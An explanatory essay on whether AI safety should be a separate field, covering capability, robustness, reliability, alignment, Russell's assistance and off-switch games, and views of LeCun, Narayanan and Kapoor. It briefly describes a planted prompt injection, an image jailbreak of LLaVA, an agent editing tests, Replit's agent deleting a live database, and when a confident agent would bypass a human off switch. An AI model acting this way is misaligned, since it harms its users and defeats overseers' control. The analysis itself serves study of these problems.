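# Is AI Safety a Separate Field? Robustness, Reliability and the Proposal to Drop the Name

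## What robustness, reliability, capability and safety mean

AI safety research usually refers to work meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers disagree about whether it should be a separate field. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known defender of the view that the separate label should be dropped because making an AI system reliably do what people intend is part of building it well. Others want a separate field because making systems more capable does not necessarily make them safer.

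*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the name is worth debating because a discipline's boundary affects what its members read, whom they work with, what standards reviewers apply and which people politicians treat as experts. These effects grow once journals, funders and university departments organise themselves around the boundary, and AI safety already has its own funders and government institutes.

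### Five terms and one coding agent

Much of the confusion comes from people using five words interchangeably. A coding agent can illustrate the differences. It is a program that uses a language model to read a company's source code, edit files and run tests, and it keeps working until the job looks finished.

Capability is what the agent can do. Testers usually report it as average success over a set of tasks, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it (crudely, as they admit) as a performance ceiling, and the gap between average and best is large. Suppose the agent fixes a certain bug in 60% of independent attempts. In five attempts, it has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once and about an 8% chance of succeeding every time. The first probability matters to a programmer who can throw away bad attempts, and the second to a firm that needs the fix to work every night.

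Robustness means keeping performance up when inputs are unusual, when they have shifted from what the developers expected, or when an adversary has chosen them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against three non-adversarial disturbances: tools that time out or return errors, interfaces with new field names or date formats, and instructions reworded without a change of meaning. Its robustness score is accuracy under the disturbance divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. A coding agent that drops from 80% to 60% when somebody rephrases the request gets 0.75, while one that scores 40% either way gets a perfect 1. The division takes capability out of the measure. Somebody who instead counted tasks solved under the reworded instructions would prefer the first agent, 60% to 40%, and might fairly ask how robustness differs from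 capability on a wider set of tasks.

The Princeton group leaves out adversaries, who need separate treatment. An attacker might plant a comment in a public code library instructing any agent that reads it to send out its company's passwords. To test for this, a researcher first has to specify the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge in a "threat model".

Reliability means performing as required every time, over repeated runs and under stated conditions. Engineers have long measured it as the probability that a system will work without failure for a set time under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this measure can currently be applied to agents. An agent may reach the right result by a dangerous route, which makes it unclear what counts as failure. Nobody can list in advance the demands an agent will meet, and the software around it keeps changing. They therefore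 use properties they can compute, including consistency.

Take ten bugs and two agents, each with 60% accuracy. One agent fixes the same six bugs on every run and never the other four. The other fixes each of the ten in three runs out of five. For each bug the consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and the overall score is the average over bugs. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04. The first agent's owners can find out which four bugs to keep for a human programmer, and the second agent's owners have nothing of the kind to go on. (The same paper also uses "reliability" as an umbrella term for consistency, robustness, safety and what it calls predictability, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence tracks its success. The vocabulary is far from settled.)

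Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it depends on both the system and its setting. A coding agent may be safe while a programmer reads every change before it goes live, but unsafe once it can write to the customer database, even if its error rate is the same. Rabanser and colleagues cite a similar case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They compute safety as one minus the product of two numbers, the probability that an agent breaks a constraint and the average severity when it does. They keep the result out of the overall reliability score because an agent that did catastrophic damage in 1% of its tasks would still get 0.99 for safety.

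The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also distinguishes reliability from safety. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "valid and reliable" and "safe" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST treats the first as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for all the other characteristics, so safety depends on reliability.

Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what people intend. Suppose the developers rewarded the coding agent for passing tests, and it learnt to edit the tests. If it does this skilfully, on every run and however the user words the request, it is capable, robust and consistent, but not aligned. Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent could do well on their metrics while pursuing goals at odds with its user's. An agent may also pursue exactly what its user wants but lack the skill to achieve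 it.

### Two definitions of intelligence

Whether safety is part of AI or an addition to it depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. On one definition, a machine is intelligent to the extent that it achieves the objectives people give it. On another, the kind of intelligence worth building means doing what people want.

Whether safety is separate from capability depends on what intelligence means. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) uses an example from the standard AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner is asked to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. If intelligence means achieving given objectives, this is an excellent robot with a foolish objective. Choosing a better objective is then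 a job outside AI proper, and "safety" is a natural name for it. But if intelligence means doing what people want, the robot is bad at its work, and repairing it is AI research.

Both definitions have merits. People can measure success at a fixed objective, and most of the field's benchmarks do. Defining success as doing what people want is closer to what a buyer of a vacuum cleaner would mean, but it doesn't specify which people count. A coding agent that helps a thief break into a bank does what its user wants. To count that as a failure, "people" has to include the bank's customers, and building AI well then involves questions of ethics and law that few engineers would consider part of their field.

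Both ways of thinking appear in one paragraph of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Its signatories said AI research had until then focused largely on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". They then asked for systems that "must do what we want them to do", and counted such work as an expansion of the field of AI itself. Russell later based his case for dropping the separate name on the second phrase.

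### How the label arose

An older term is "friendly AI", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined for superintelligent machines that would reliably carry out human values. By 2008 he was arguing that designers should build friendliness in from the start and should expect their own designs to have flaws. So the idea that safety is part of design is at least as old as the idea of a separate field, and it came from someone many now regard as a founder of that field. In 2011 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduced the phrase "AI safety engineering" at a conference.

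By January 2015, some people were being called AI safety researchers. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, counts over 70 "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" among the letter's first signatories. It names three of the safety researchers: Yudkowsky, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. It describes Russell as an AI professor.

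The word "safety" does not appear in the letter, which uses "robust and beneficial" instead, as does the institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). The wording may have been chosen out of tact. Max Tegmark, the physicist who is president of the institute, reportedly circulated the letter to find common ground between researchers who feared superintelligence and researchers who thought press coverage of such fears was giving their field a bad name. It worked. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Yudkowsky both signed the letter, and more than 11,000 people have signed it since.

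The following year "AI safety" went into the title of a technical paper. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit them with setting the field's early technical agenda. They used the phrase at arm's length. Their own word was "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and they remarked that public discussions often gave the name "AI safety" to the work of reducing accident risk. Their illustration was an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

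- It knocks over a vase because the shortest path runs through it (negative side effects).
- It earns its reward for a tidy room by switching off its own vision, so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, although it can't ask the staff about every object (scalable oversight).
- It should try out ways of mopping, but never a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
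- It takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (robustness to distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues sorted these problems by their source. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Oversight is hard when the objective is right but takes too much time or effort to check often. In the last two cases, the objective is right but the problem arises during learning. Amodei and colleagues saw no need to invoke superintelligence and observed that similar accidents occur in almost any engineering discipline. They also expected that solving the problems would lead to more useful systems. A reader who didn't know the paper's title could easily take it for an argument on Russell's side.

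### Verification, validity, security and control

The 2015 letter came with a longer list of research priorities by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, which includes the vacuum cleaner example (2016 is the year of a later online copy). The half on short-term priorities has three parts: the economics of AI, law and ethics, and "Computer Science Research for Robust AI". The list therefore placed robustness under computer science from the beginning, and divided it into four kinds of work.

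To verify a system is to answer the question "Did I build the system right?" The engineer proves that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. Programmers had already done this for seL4, a complete operating-system kernel with a mathematical guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. An engineer might similarly prove that the coding agent can never write to a file outside its own folder.

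Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" A system can misbehave even when a proof about it holds. The proof's assumptions may be false in the real world, as when the agent's folder turns out to be a link to the live server, or the requirement itself may be a mistake, as it was for the vacuum cleaner. Russell and colleagues point out that no proof can rule out a mistaken requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

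Security concerns deliberate manipulation of a system by people with no right to interfere with it. The document has no catchphrase for security, but one could be "Can someone else make my system go wrong?"

Control concerns the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* says people might want to keep a meaningful say over vehicles and weapons, and proposes automated cars as a place to work out how a machine and a driver should hand control to each other.

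The long-term half of the document applies the same four headings to machines that might surpass people at most mental work. Verification now includes proving things about systems that rewrite themselves, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes harder. Validity includes learning human values, and the risk that a very capable system will seize control of its own reward signal. Security includes "containers" for systems that might behave badly outside them. Control includes systems with a reason to avoid being switched off, since a machine that is off can't finish its task. These worries are now central to AI safety, and Russell and colleagues called the whole programme "AI robustness research".

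That supports people who see no need for a second field, but it depends on a broad definition of "robust". The document defines the word to mean that the benefits of AI "are guaranteed", which is far more than maintaining performance on unusual inputs. To include the learning of human values, the definition had to cover alignment as well. A year later, Amodei and colleagues reversed the classification and made robustness one of five safety problems. The classification is still not settled. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats "Safety and Robustness" as a single dimension of trustworthiness, with value alignment as background.

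### Three questions that get run together

People differ on which of these terms includes which, so they can easily argue past one another. The debate involves at least three separate questions: whether robustness is part of capability, whether safety needs its own field, and whether the name "AI safety" should be dropped.

Whether robustness and reliability are part of capability depends partly on how one measures them and partly on whether the scores in fact rise together. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring reliability, because a system that succeeds on every run is consistent, but they call this practically vacuous for systems below that limit. They note that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, and they expect researchers to keep writing harder tests as agents improve.

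Whether safety needs its own field is a question about how to divide labour. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition covers bias and invasions of privacy as well as catastrophes. It is broader than two definitions they reject, one that limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems and one that makes it a branch of safety engineering. Because their definition depends on a project's purpose, the same method for making a coding agent robust could fall inside the field in one laboratory and outside it in another. They also accept that one piece of work can belong to several disciplines at once.

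Whether to drop the name "AI safety" depends on how it affects people who read it in job advertisements, grant calls and laws, so the definitions can't settle the question.

People can combine the answers in more ways than the public argument suggests. Someone may think robustness is plainly part of capability and therefore want a separate field to study the harm that a robust and capable system can still do. Someone else may measure reliability separately from capability but leave that work to the engineers who build the agents. Rabanser and colleagues lean toward this view when they present reliability testing as a way to speed up development. A funder could also drop the name "AI safety" if it put off engineers the funder hoped to recruit, and still keep paying for every project in the field.

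## Russell's case for building safe AI and dropping the separate name

Russell has argued for about a decade, in lectures, interviews and his book *Human Compatible* (2019), that researchers should build AI systems to be safe from the start instead of making them safe afterwards. The evidence that he also wants to drop the phrase "AI safety research" is much weaker.

### What Russell proposed

Russell made his clearest statement in July 2024, when he told a meeting of safety researchers organised by the research group FAR.AI that he wanted a "linguistic change" (Russell, 2024, *AI: What If We Succeed?*). He called the common phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because it assumes that somebody else supplies the AI and the safety community then gets to work on it. People would be in the same position if an alien spaceship landed on Earth and they had to make its contents safe without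 knowing what they were. Russell thinks this is hopeless. He wants researchers to build systems so that safety follows from how they are built, and he said that "AI generally, not AI safety, but AI" would have to become more like aviation and nuclear power.

So he asked his listeners to describe the job differently. He didn't ask them to stop calling it AI safety, and later in the talk he used the phrase himself.

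The idea had already appeared in the title of a podcast episode with Russell from the previous December, London Futurists' *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI* (2023), and its substance goes back at least to 2015. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported on a public lecture he had given in Cambridge. In slides with the same title as the lecture, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell proposed "Not just AI" but "provably beneficial AI". He wrote that ensuring good outcomes should be "an intrinsic part of the field", just as containment is part of fusion research, and his summary called for a fundamental change in how the field defines itself. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), an interview from the same spring, begins with his view that the field's goal should be AI "provably aligned"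 with human values.

The proposal to drop the name comes from a second-hand summary. Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, introduced a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, with Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at the AI company DeepMind. Kohli regards robustness as part of making machine learning work at all. According to Wiblin and Harris, Russell had suggested that people might stop using the term "AI safety research" if Kohli is right. They didn't quote him or say where he had suggested it. They listed his 2015 lecture among the works discussed in the show and may have had it in mind, but its slides redefine AI and contain nothing about what to call safety research. It seems fair to credit Russell with the argument for dropping the label and with having floated the idea on one condition, but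 not with campaigning for it.

The bridge comparison that usually accompanies this argument is also hard to trace. Wiblin and Harris open their notes by saying that nobody makes a few "bridge not falling down engineers" responsible for keeping a bridge up. In the interview itself, Wiblin tells Kohli that he can't remember who gave him the analogy. Russell talked about bridges on the same podcast a year later, but his point was about who should be allowed to build them.

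### From a wrong definition to safety by construction

Russell's argument starts from what he sees as a mistake in how AI researchers defined their subject. In a New York Times article, Russell (2019) called the usual approach the "standard model", in which people supply a fixed objective and a machine counts as intelligent if it achieves it. Many fields outside AI also assume that somebody has already supplied the right objective. 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 interview, lists some examples: statisticians minimise expected loss, control engineers minimise a cost function, and economists design mechanisms to maximise utility or profit. Questioning the objective is not part of the optimiser's job in any of these fields.

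Russell argues that people are bad at writing objectives. His favourite example is a simulation by Karl Sims, who wanted to evolve creatures that could run. As Russell remembers it, Sims scored each creature by the maximum speed of its centre of mass, and evolution produced immensely tall trees that fell over. Russell's other example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. If the objective is clicks, he argues, an algorithm can do well by changing users' opinions until their clicks are easier to predict. He concedes that he hasn't seen the companies' code and is reasoning about what a simple learning algorithm would do. By Russell's account, Yann LeCun once told him online that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine the wrong objective. Russell asked about click-through at Facebook, and LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using it because it was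 the wrong objective.

A wrong objective becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable. Russell points out in his slides that when designers leave some human value out of an objective, the best policy often pushes that value to an extreme. A coding agent told to cut the running time of a test suite, but not told what the tests are for, does best by deleting every test. A weak agent might never find that solution, but a strong one can, and it can also infer that it has to stay switched on to finish. Russell illustrates this last point in the undated slides of another talk, *AI: The Story So Far*, by remarking that it's hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead.

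He therefore changes the definition. What people should want are machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. People can't write those objectives down completely, so the machine has to treat them as unknown. The core of the approach, he says in *AI and uncertainty*, is to stop assuming that the machine has "a fixed objective that is perfectly known". *Human Compatible* sets out three principles:

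- The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences.
- The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell and his colleagues turned the principles into a formal problem called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, based on how well things go for the human. The human knows what she wants, but the robot has only a probability distribution over what she might want. The robot therefore does better if it asks questions and explores cautiously, and the human does better if she teaches it, even when a lesson isn't the most efficient way of doing the task. The robot gets much of its information by watching. In Russell's example, a man who presses some buttons on a cash machine and takes the money is probably withdrawing cash, but if he steps back and does it all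 again in front of a camera, he is probably an actor.

Russell says he has spent over a decade looking for a mathematical problem such that people will be happy with the machine's solution "no matter how well it solves it". His case for a single field depends on the assistance game being such a problem. A fixed objective doesn't meet this condition, because a better solver does more damage when the objective is wrong. If assistance games do meet it, any advance in solving them makes a machine both more capable and safer, and separate safety researchers would have nothing left to add.

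Large language models don't fit this scheme, and Russell thinks they don't really fit the standard model either. Developers train them to imitate human writing, and people write in pursuit of goals. He argues that a good imitator is likely to pick up those goals and pursue them as its own, as when a chatbot tried to persuade a user to marry it. By "making AI safe", Russell means the process he described to CNN (2023), in which a company trains a model on trillions of words, gets a system that behaves very badly, and corrects it by saying "Good dog!" and "Bad dog!" until it misbehaves less.

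Russell has some evidence that this kind of after-training can be bypassed. In a public interview with Imane Bello of the Future of Life Institute (Bello 2024, *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*), he described an experiment on LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. The researchers took a picture of the Eiffel Tower and made 20 or 30 invisible changes among its million or so pixels, choosing changes that made the model more likely to begin its next answer with "sure". When given that picture, the model answered questions that its developers had trained it to refuse. Such an attack is strong evidence against after-training but weaker evidence for assistance games, since a solver that processes images with a neural network could be open to the same attack.

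### The off-switch game

Russell's claim that safety follows from solving the right problem is easiest to check in the case of the off switch. Suppose a coding agent has found some old database tables and could delete them to free up space. Deleting them is worth +10 to the company if nobody needs them and −20 if somebody does. From its evidence, the agent estimates a 0.6 probability that nobody needs them.

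Under the standard model, the agent has a fixed objective, such as earning 10 points for freeing the space. If there's a 40% chance that a programmer will switch the agent off first, its expected score is 6 if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch, since the objective includes no penalty for doing so.

In the assistance game the agent's payoff is whatever the deletion is worth to the company, and it has three options:

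- Deleting the tables at once gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off gives 0.
- Announcing the plan and leaving the programmer free to switch it off gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if she always judges correctly.

The agent does best by leaving the switch alone, because she will use it only when deletion would do harm, and so her decision gives the agent information it lacks. This holds without an added rule about obeying people. Russell outlines the same reasoning in his slides: the robot is uncertain about the true objective, which gives it a reason to let itself be switched off.

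Real programmers make mistakes, so suppose she judges wrongly at a rate *e*, whether the deletion is good or bad. She then vetoes some good deletions, worth 10 each, and allows some bad ones, worth −20 each. Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 20, or 6 − 14*e*. That is 4.6 if she is wrong one time in ten, 1.8 if she is wrong three times in ten, and zero at *e* = 3/7, about 43%. Above that rate, the agent should switch itself off without consulting her, because switching off is worth 0 and deferring is worth less.

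The two kinds of mistake have different effects, though. A programmer who approves every deletion without reading the request never blocks a good one but also never catches a bad one. Deferring to her gives −2, the same as if the agent had gone ahead alone.

A more serious problem appears when the agent becomes more confident. Once it puts the chance that deletion is harmless above two thirds, its best alternative to deferring is to delete the tables. As its confidence rises further, the programmer's error rate must be lower and lower for deferring to be the better choice.

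| Agent's probability that deletion is harmless | Value of deleting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

When the agent is 99% sure its action is good, it expects a higher payoff from bypassing a programmer who is wrong 5% of the time (9.7) than from deferring to her (about 9.4). Since the agent is supposed to learn people's preferences over time, its reason for leaving the off switch alone weakens as it learns.

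A defender of the approach can answer that the agent is right to go ahead. If the 0.99 is accurate, the company is better off when it does, and few parents would want a small child to be able to stop an automated car on a motorway. I find this answer correct but not very reassuring, because it assumes the agent's confidence is justified.

Suppose the true chance is 0.6, but the agent estimates it at 0.99 because it misunderstands how the company works. It deletes the tables, and the company gets −2 on average, compared with 5.3 if the agent had left the decision even to the programmer with a 5% error rate. The off switch matters most when the machine is wrong about people, but if the machine is also confident, this calculation gives it no reason to leave the switch working.

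One remedy is to start the machine with a wide range of possible human preferences and make it averse to risk. Russell listed both measures in his 2015 slides. A wide range makes the machine slower to become confident in the wrong preferences, but it can't help if the designers left out what people really want.

Russell doesn't claim that his solution is complete. In his 2024 talk he said that people will be happy with it "under certain assumptions", and he went through several that fail in practice. Real people don't act rationally on their preferences. There are also many people, and there will be many machines. Players often can't see everything that matters. Russell said that this doesn't lead a robot in the game to tidy a room by pushing everything under the bed, but it does cause other failures that don't occur when the players can see everything. Preferences can also change. If an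 agent could persuade the staff to stop caring about the old tables, a deletion worth −20 would become one worth +10, so somebody has to specify that manipulation doesn't count as help. The most encouraging result he reported was that assistance-game solvers had begun to work in the video game Minecraft, where they infer what a player is building and help with it, though he said that nobody should throw away ChatGPT yet.

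Another problem is getting the objective into the machine, since the game only stipulates that the robot is trying to maximise the human's payoff. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose reply to Kohli appears in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019), worries most about systems that understand what a person wants but aren't trying to help them get it. Russell told 80,000 Hours that many agents trained by reinforcement learning contain no representation of their objective at all. An engineer can't simply open such a system and replace a fixed objective with an uncertain one.

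This limits the argument about names. Safety comes with capability if researchers switch to methods for which something like the assistance-game result holds. While they keep training large language models, somebody has to work on making those poorly understood systems safe. Russell says they should change methods. Besides assistance games, he suggests building systems from components that engineers understand, and "formal oracles" that only choose the next valid step in a proof. Someone who doubts that companies will change methods can accept his whole analysis and still want people who specialise in making existing systems safer.

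### Bridges, aircraft and reactors

Russell makes his case sound like common sense by comparing AI with older engineering. He told Bello that before 500 people take a lift to the 63rd floor, somebody has calculated what loads and wind speeds the building can stand. AI companies have nothing similar. He also imagines an alternative history in which aviation firms breed ever larger birds to carry passengers, and the regulator rejects the birds because they keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the sea. The fortune the firms have spent on breeding gives nobody else a reason to fly on the birds.

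These examples support the claim that safety belongs in the design, but not the idea that a mature field can do without safety specialists. The regulator in the bird story is a separate body with the power to refuse. Russell described this kind of outside control when he told 80,000 Hours that only people with a professional engineering qualification may build a bridge, under enforced rules on design, checking, testing and materials. "And still, bridges fall down," he said. He expected AI to need a similar system and thought it would take a long time, since medicine took about a century to get from its 19th-century disasters to a working drug regulator.

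Russell's aviation example supports the same point. He says Boeing persuaded the US government to relax the certification of new aircraft. The company then introduced the 737 Max, which crashed twice and killed 346 people. Keeping aircraft in the air was surely already part of the Boeing engineers' job, but the outside check on their work had weakened. Russell contrasts Boeing with Airbus, which makes extensive use of mathematical proofs that its flight software works correctly. He concludes that safety requires both better construction and an independent inspector. The popular form of the bridge analogy leaves out the inspector.

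Safety engineers noticed a gap between their profession and Russell's subject. On a mailing list about safety-critical systems, Les Chambers (2024), in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, complained that AI companies were ignoring 50 years of process development in his field. Peter Ladkin (2024) replied with praise for Russell, but explained that Russell used "safety" to mean all the social implications of AI, including military uses, and not only functional safety, which is Ladkin's field. Their discipline exists because building a system and showing that it is safe require somewhat different skills.

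Fusion is a less helpful comparison because anyone who wants a working reactor has to solve containment first. If the hot plasma escapes its magnetic confinement, it cools and the reaction stops, whereas an AI system that escapes its owners' control may keep working very well. Fission is a closer comparison. Russell asks what people would say to somebody who planned to build a power station by making a big pile of enriched uranium and had no idea how to stop it from exploding.

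The older fields also know fairly well what counts as failure, such as a bridge collapsing under a load it was meant to hold. Russell admits in his 2024 talk that "safe" is too general a property for a developer to prove, since it depends on context and culture. He therefore proposes "red lines", a short list of things a system must never do, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons. Developers would have to show in advance that their system won't cross them. This narrower goal is sensible, but somebody still has to choose the lines, and a proof covers only the harms on the list. For the same reason, his remark that properly constructed systems wouldn't need any testing looks too strong; aircraft makers still fly prototypes after proving things about their software.

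Safe methods of building AI also don't stop people who choose not to use them. Russell would like computers to refuse any program that doesn't come with a proof of its safety. The hardware would check the proof using a technique from the 1990s called proof-carrying code. He chose hardware because, as Stellar Moments summarises his argument, anyone can copy malicious software for free and publish it anonymously, but making chips takes hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment and tens of thousands of engineers. This plan to keep unsafe AI off other people's machines would need specialists even if every respectable laboratory had adopted assistance games.

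### An association for AI safety

Russell called "making AI safe" a trap, but he ended the same talk by asking for an international association for AI safety. It would hold a global conference, speak for "the safety community" and lobby on its behalf. He also wanted a research institute with funding on a global scale, and AI safety companies that could operate on a similar scale to the "unsafe AI companies". He complained that somebody had apparently removed safety as a topic from the series of government summits on AI. He later helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

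Russell uses the term for his own work too. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview with the foundation's AI programme, he recommends his 2021 Reith Lectures to readers who want to know about "AI safety".

Much of this is consistent with the slogan. The companies he has in mind would produce whole AI systems that are provably safe, which is how he thinks everyone should do AI. He distinguishes them from government safety institutes, which are meant to act as gatekeepers. Even the association's name uses "safe" to describe the AI to be built.

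The association is harder to reconcile with the view that safety isn't a separate subject, because representing a safety community presupposes that one exists. The two are consistent if the separate organisation is temporary. In Russell's view, most of the field still works on the wrong problem, and the minority who want to change it need conferences, money and a public voice until they succeed. He told 80,000 Hours in 2020 that he thought the revised model of AI would eventually replace the standard one as what everybody learns. The name would then lose its purpose, much as in the 2019 paraphrase, which says the term should be retired if safety really is part of building AI.

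Nothing he has said more recently suggests he thinks the time has come. In a December 2025 interview on The Diary Of CEO podcast, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), he argued that companies were putting speed and profit ahead of safety and called for effective regulation and a fundamental shift in how they design AI systems. The episode's summary describes him as "a leading AI safety researcher".

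## The view that reliability is ordinary engineering and customers will demand it

The example of aviation can also support a calmer view than Russell's. Some researchers agree with him that safety is part of building AI, but they expect ordinary engineering to provide it, partly because customers won't buy products that don't work. Yann LeCun has long made the engineering argument, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have added the economic one.

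### LeCun's jet engines

LeCun thinks people are trying to solve the problem too early. "Worrying about superhuman AI alignment today is like worrying turbojet engine safety in 1920," he wrote, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. TechSpot reported that he made a similar comparison to the BBC, saying that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe because nobody had invented one.

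In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his time as Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun said that once jets existed, airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". He thinks it is as silly to imagine people switching on an untested superintelligent machine as to imagine them putting a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. He also said that almost anyone can think of ways for an engine to explode, but designing one that doesn't takes expertise.

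LeCun concedes in the forum passage that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but says it won't wipe out humanity. TIME's editors added a note to the interview pointing out that trial and error in aviation killed thousands of passengers. His analogy depends heavily on the size of the accidents, because engineers can use what they learn from a crash only if they are still able to build another aircraft.

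One of his two reasons for expecting AI to stay under control is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Orangutans, he says, are smart but have no such desire because they aren't social animals. This doesn't address Russell's coffee example, in which the machine resists being switched off only because it couldn't then finish its errand.

LeCun's other reason is that designers can hard-wire objectives into a system so that it can't produce an output that breaks them. He compares writing these guardrails to writing laws for people. That comparison makes the job sound harder than he suggests, because people find loopholes in laws and courts spend much of their time on cases the drafters didn't foresee. Guardrails, like Russell's red lines, cover only the harms that somebody thought to include.

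### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, and Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for slow adoption in dangerous work.

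Part of their evidence is a list of about 50 ways in which institutions use machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do. Most of these still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Self-driving cars are another example. The game-playing program AlphaZero learnt by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor call the underlying problem a "capability-reliability gap" and say it has also held back AI agents. (Kapoor later worked on the Princeton measurements of agent reliability.)

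They are sceptical of two popular ways of controlling AI. One leaves safety decisions to the model and hopes that its training was good enough. The other has a person approve every action, which removes most of the benefit of automation and tends to turn the person into a rubber stamp. They prefer methods that engineers already use in other systems:

- Auditors check a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
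- Monitors alert a person when its behaviour departs from what they expect.
- Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set threshold.
- Access rules give it only the permissions that its task requires.
- Designers make its actions reversible wherever they can.

A company might give a coding agent a copy of its customer database instead of the live one, keep backups of everything the agent deletes, and halt it automatically if it starts changing hundreds of files. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of this work. They write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They also expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them.

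On this view, developers and the firms that deploy AI should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and regulation should fill the gaps where the market gives too little incentive. Its proponents expect machines that misunderstand their orders to be caught early. A robot that steals paperclips because somebody told it to fetch some as quickly as possible would be taken back for repair long before anyone gave it important work.

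This argument assumes that behaviour in small jobs predicts behaviour in large ones. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass all the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects six of their theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough.

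Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask anyone to drop the name "AI safety". They credit technical AI safety research with a "great abundance of ideas" for preventing accidents. In remarks published by O'Reilly, Narayanan said he was glad that many people were thinking carefully about the subject, and called safety "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions". Even this optimistic view relies on regulation as well as customer demand.

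### Safety outside the model

In another essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most safety questions can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use a model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model can't access. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better defences.

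The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument is weaker for accidents, reward hacking and other failures, and they accept exceptions such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket rules are unhelpful. The two sides seem fairly close, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is useful.

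Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example complicates the idea that safety is just part of building AI well. The people who maintain email filters do ordinary engineering, but they may have nothing to do with the company that built the model, and that company's customers don't pay for the filters. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences impose "a great cost on the rest of society".

### When buyers will pay for reliability

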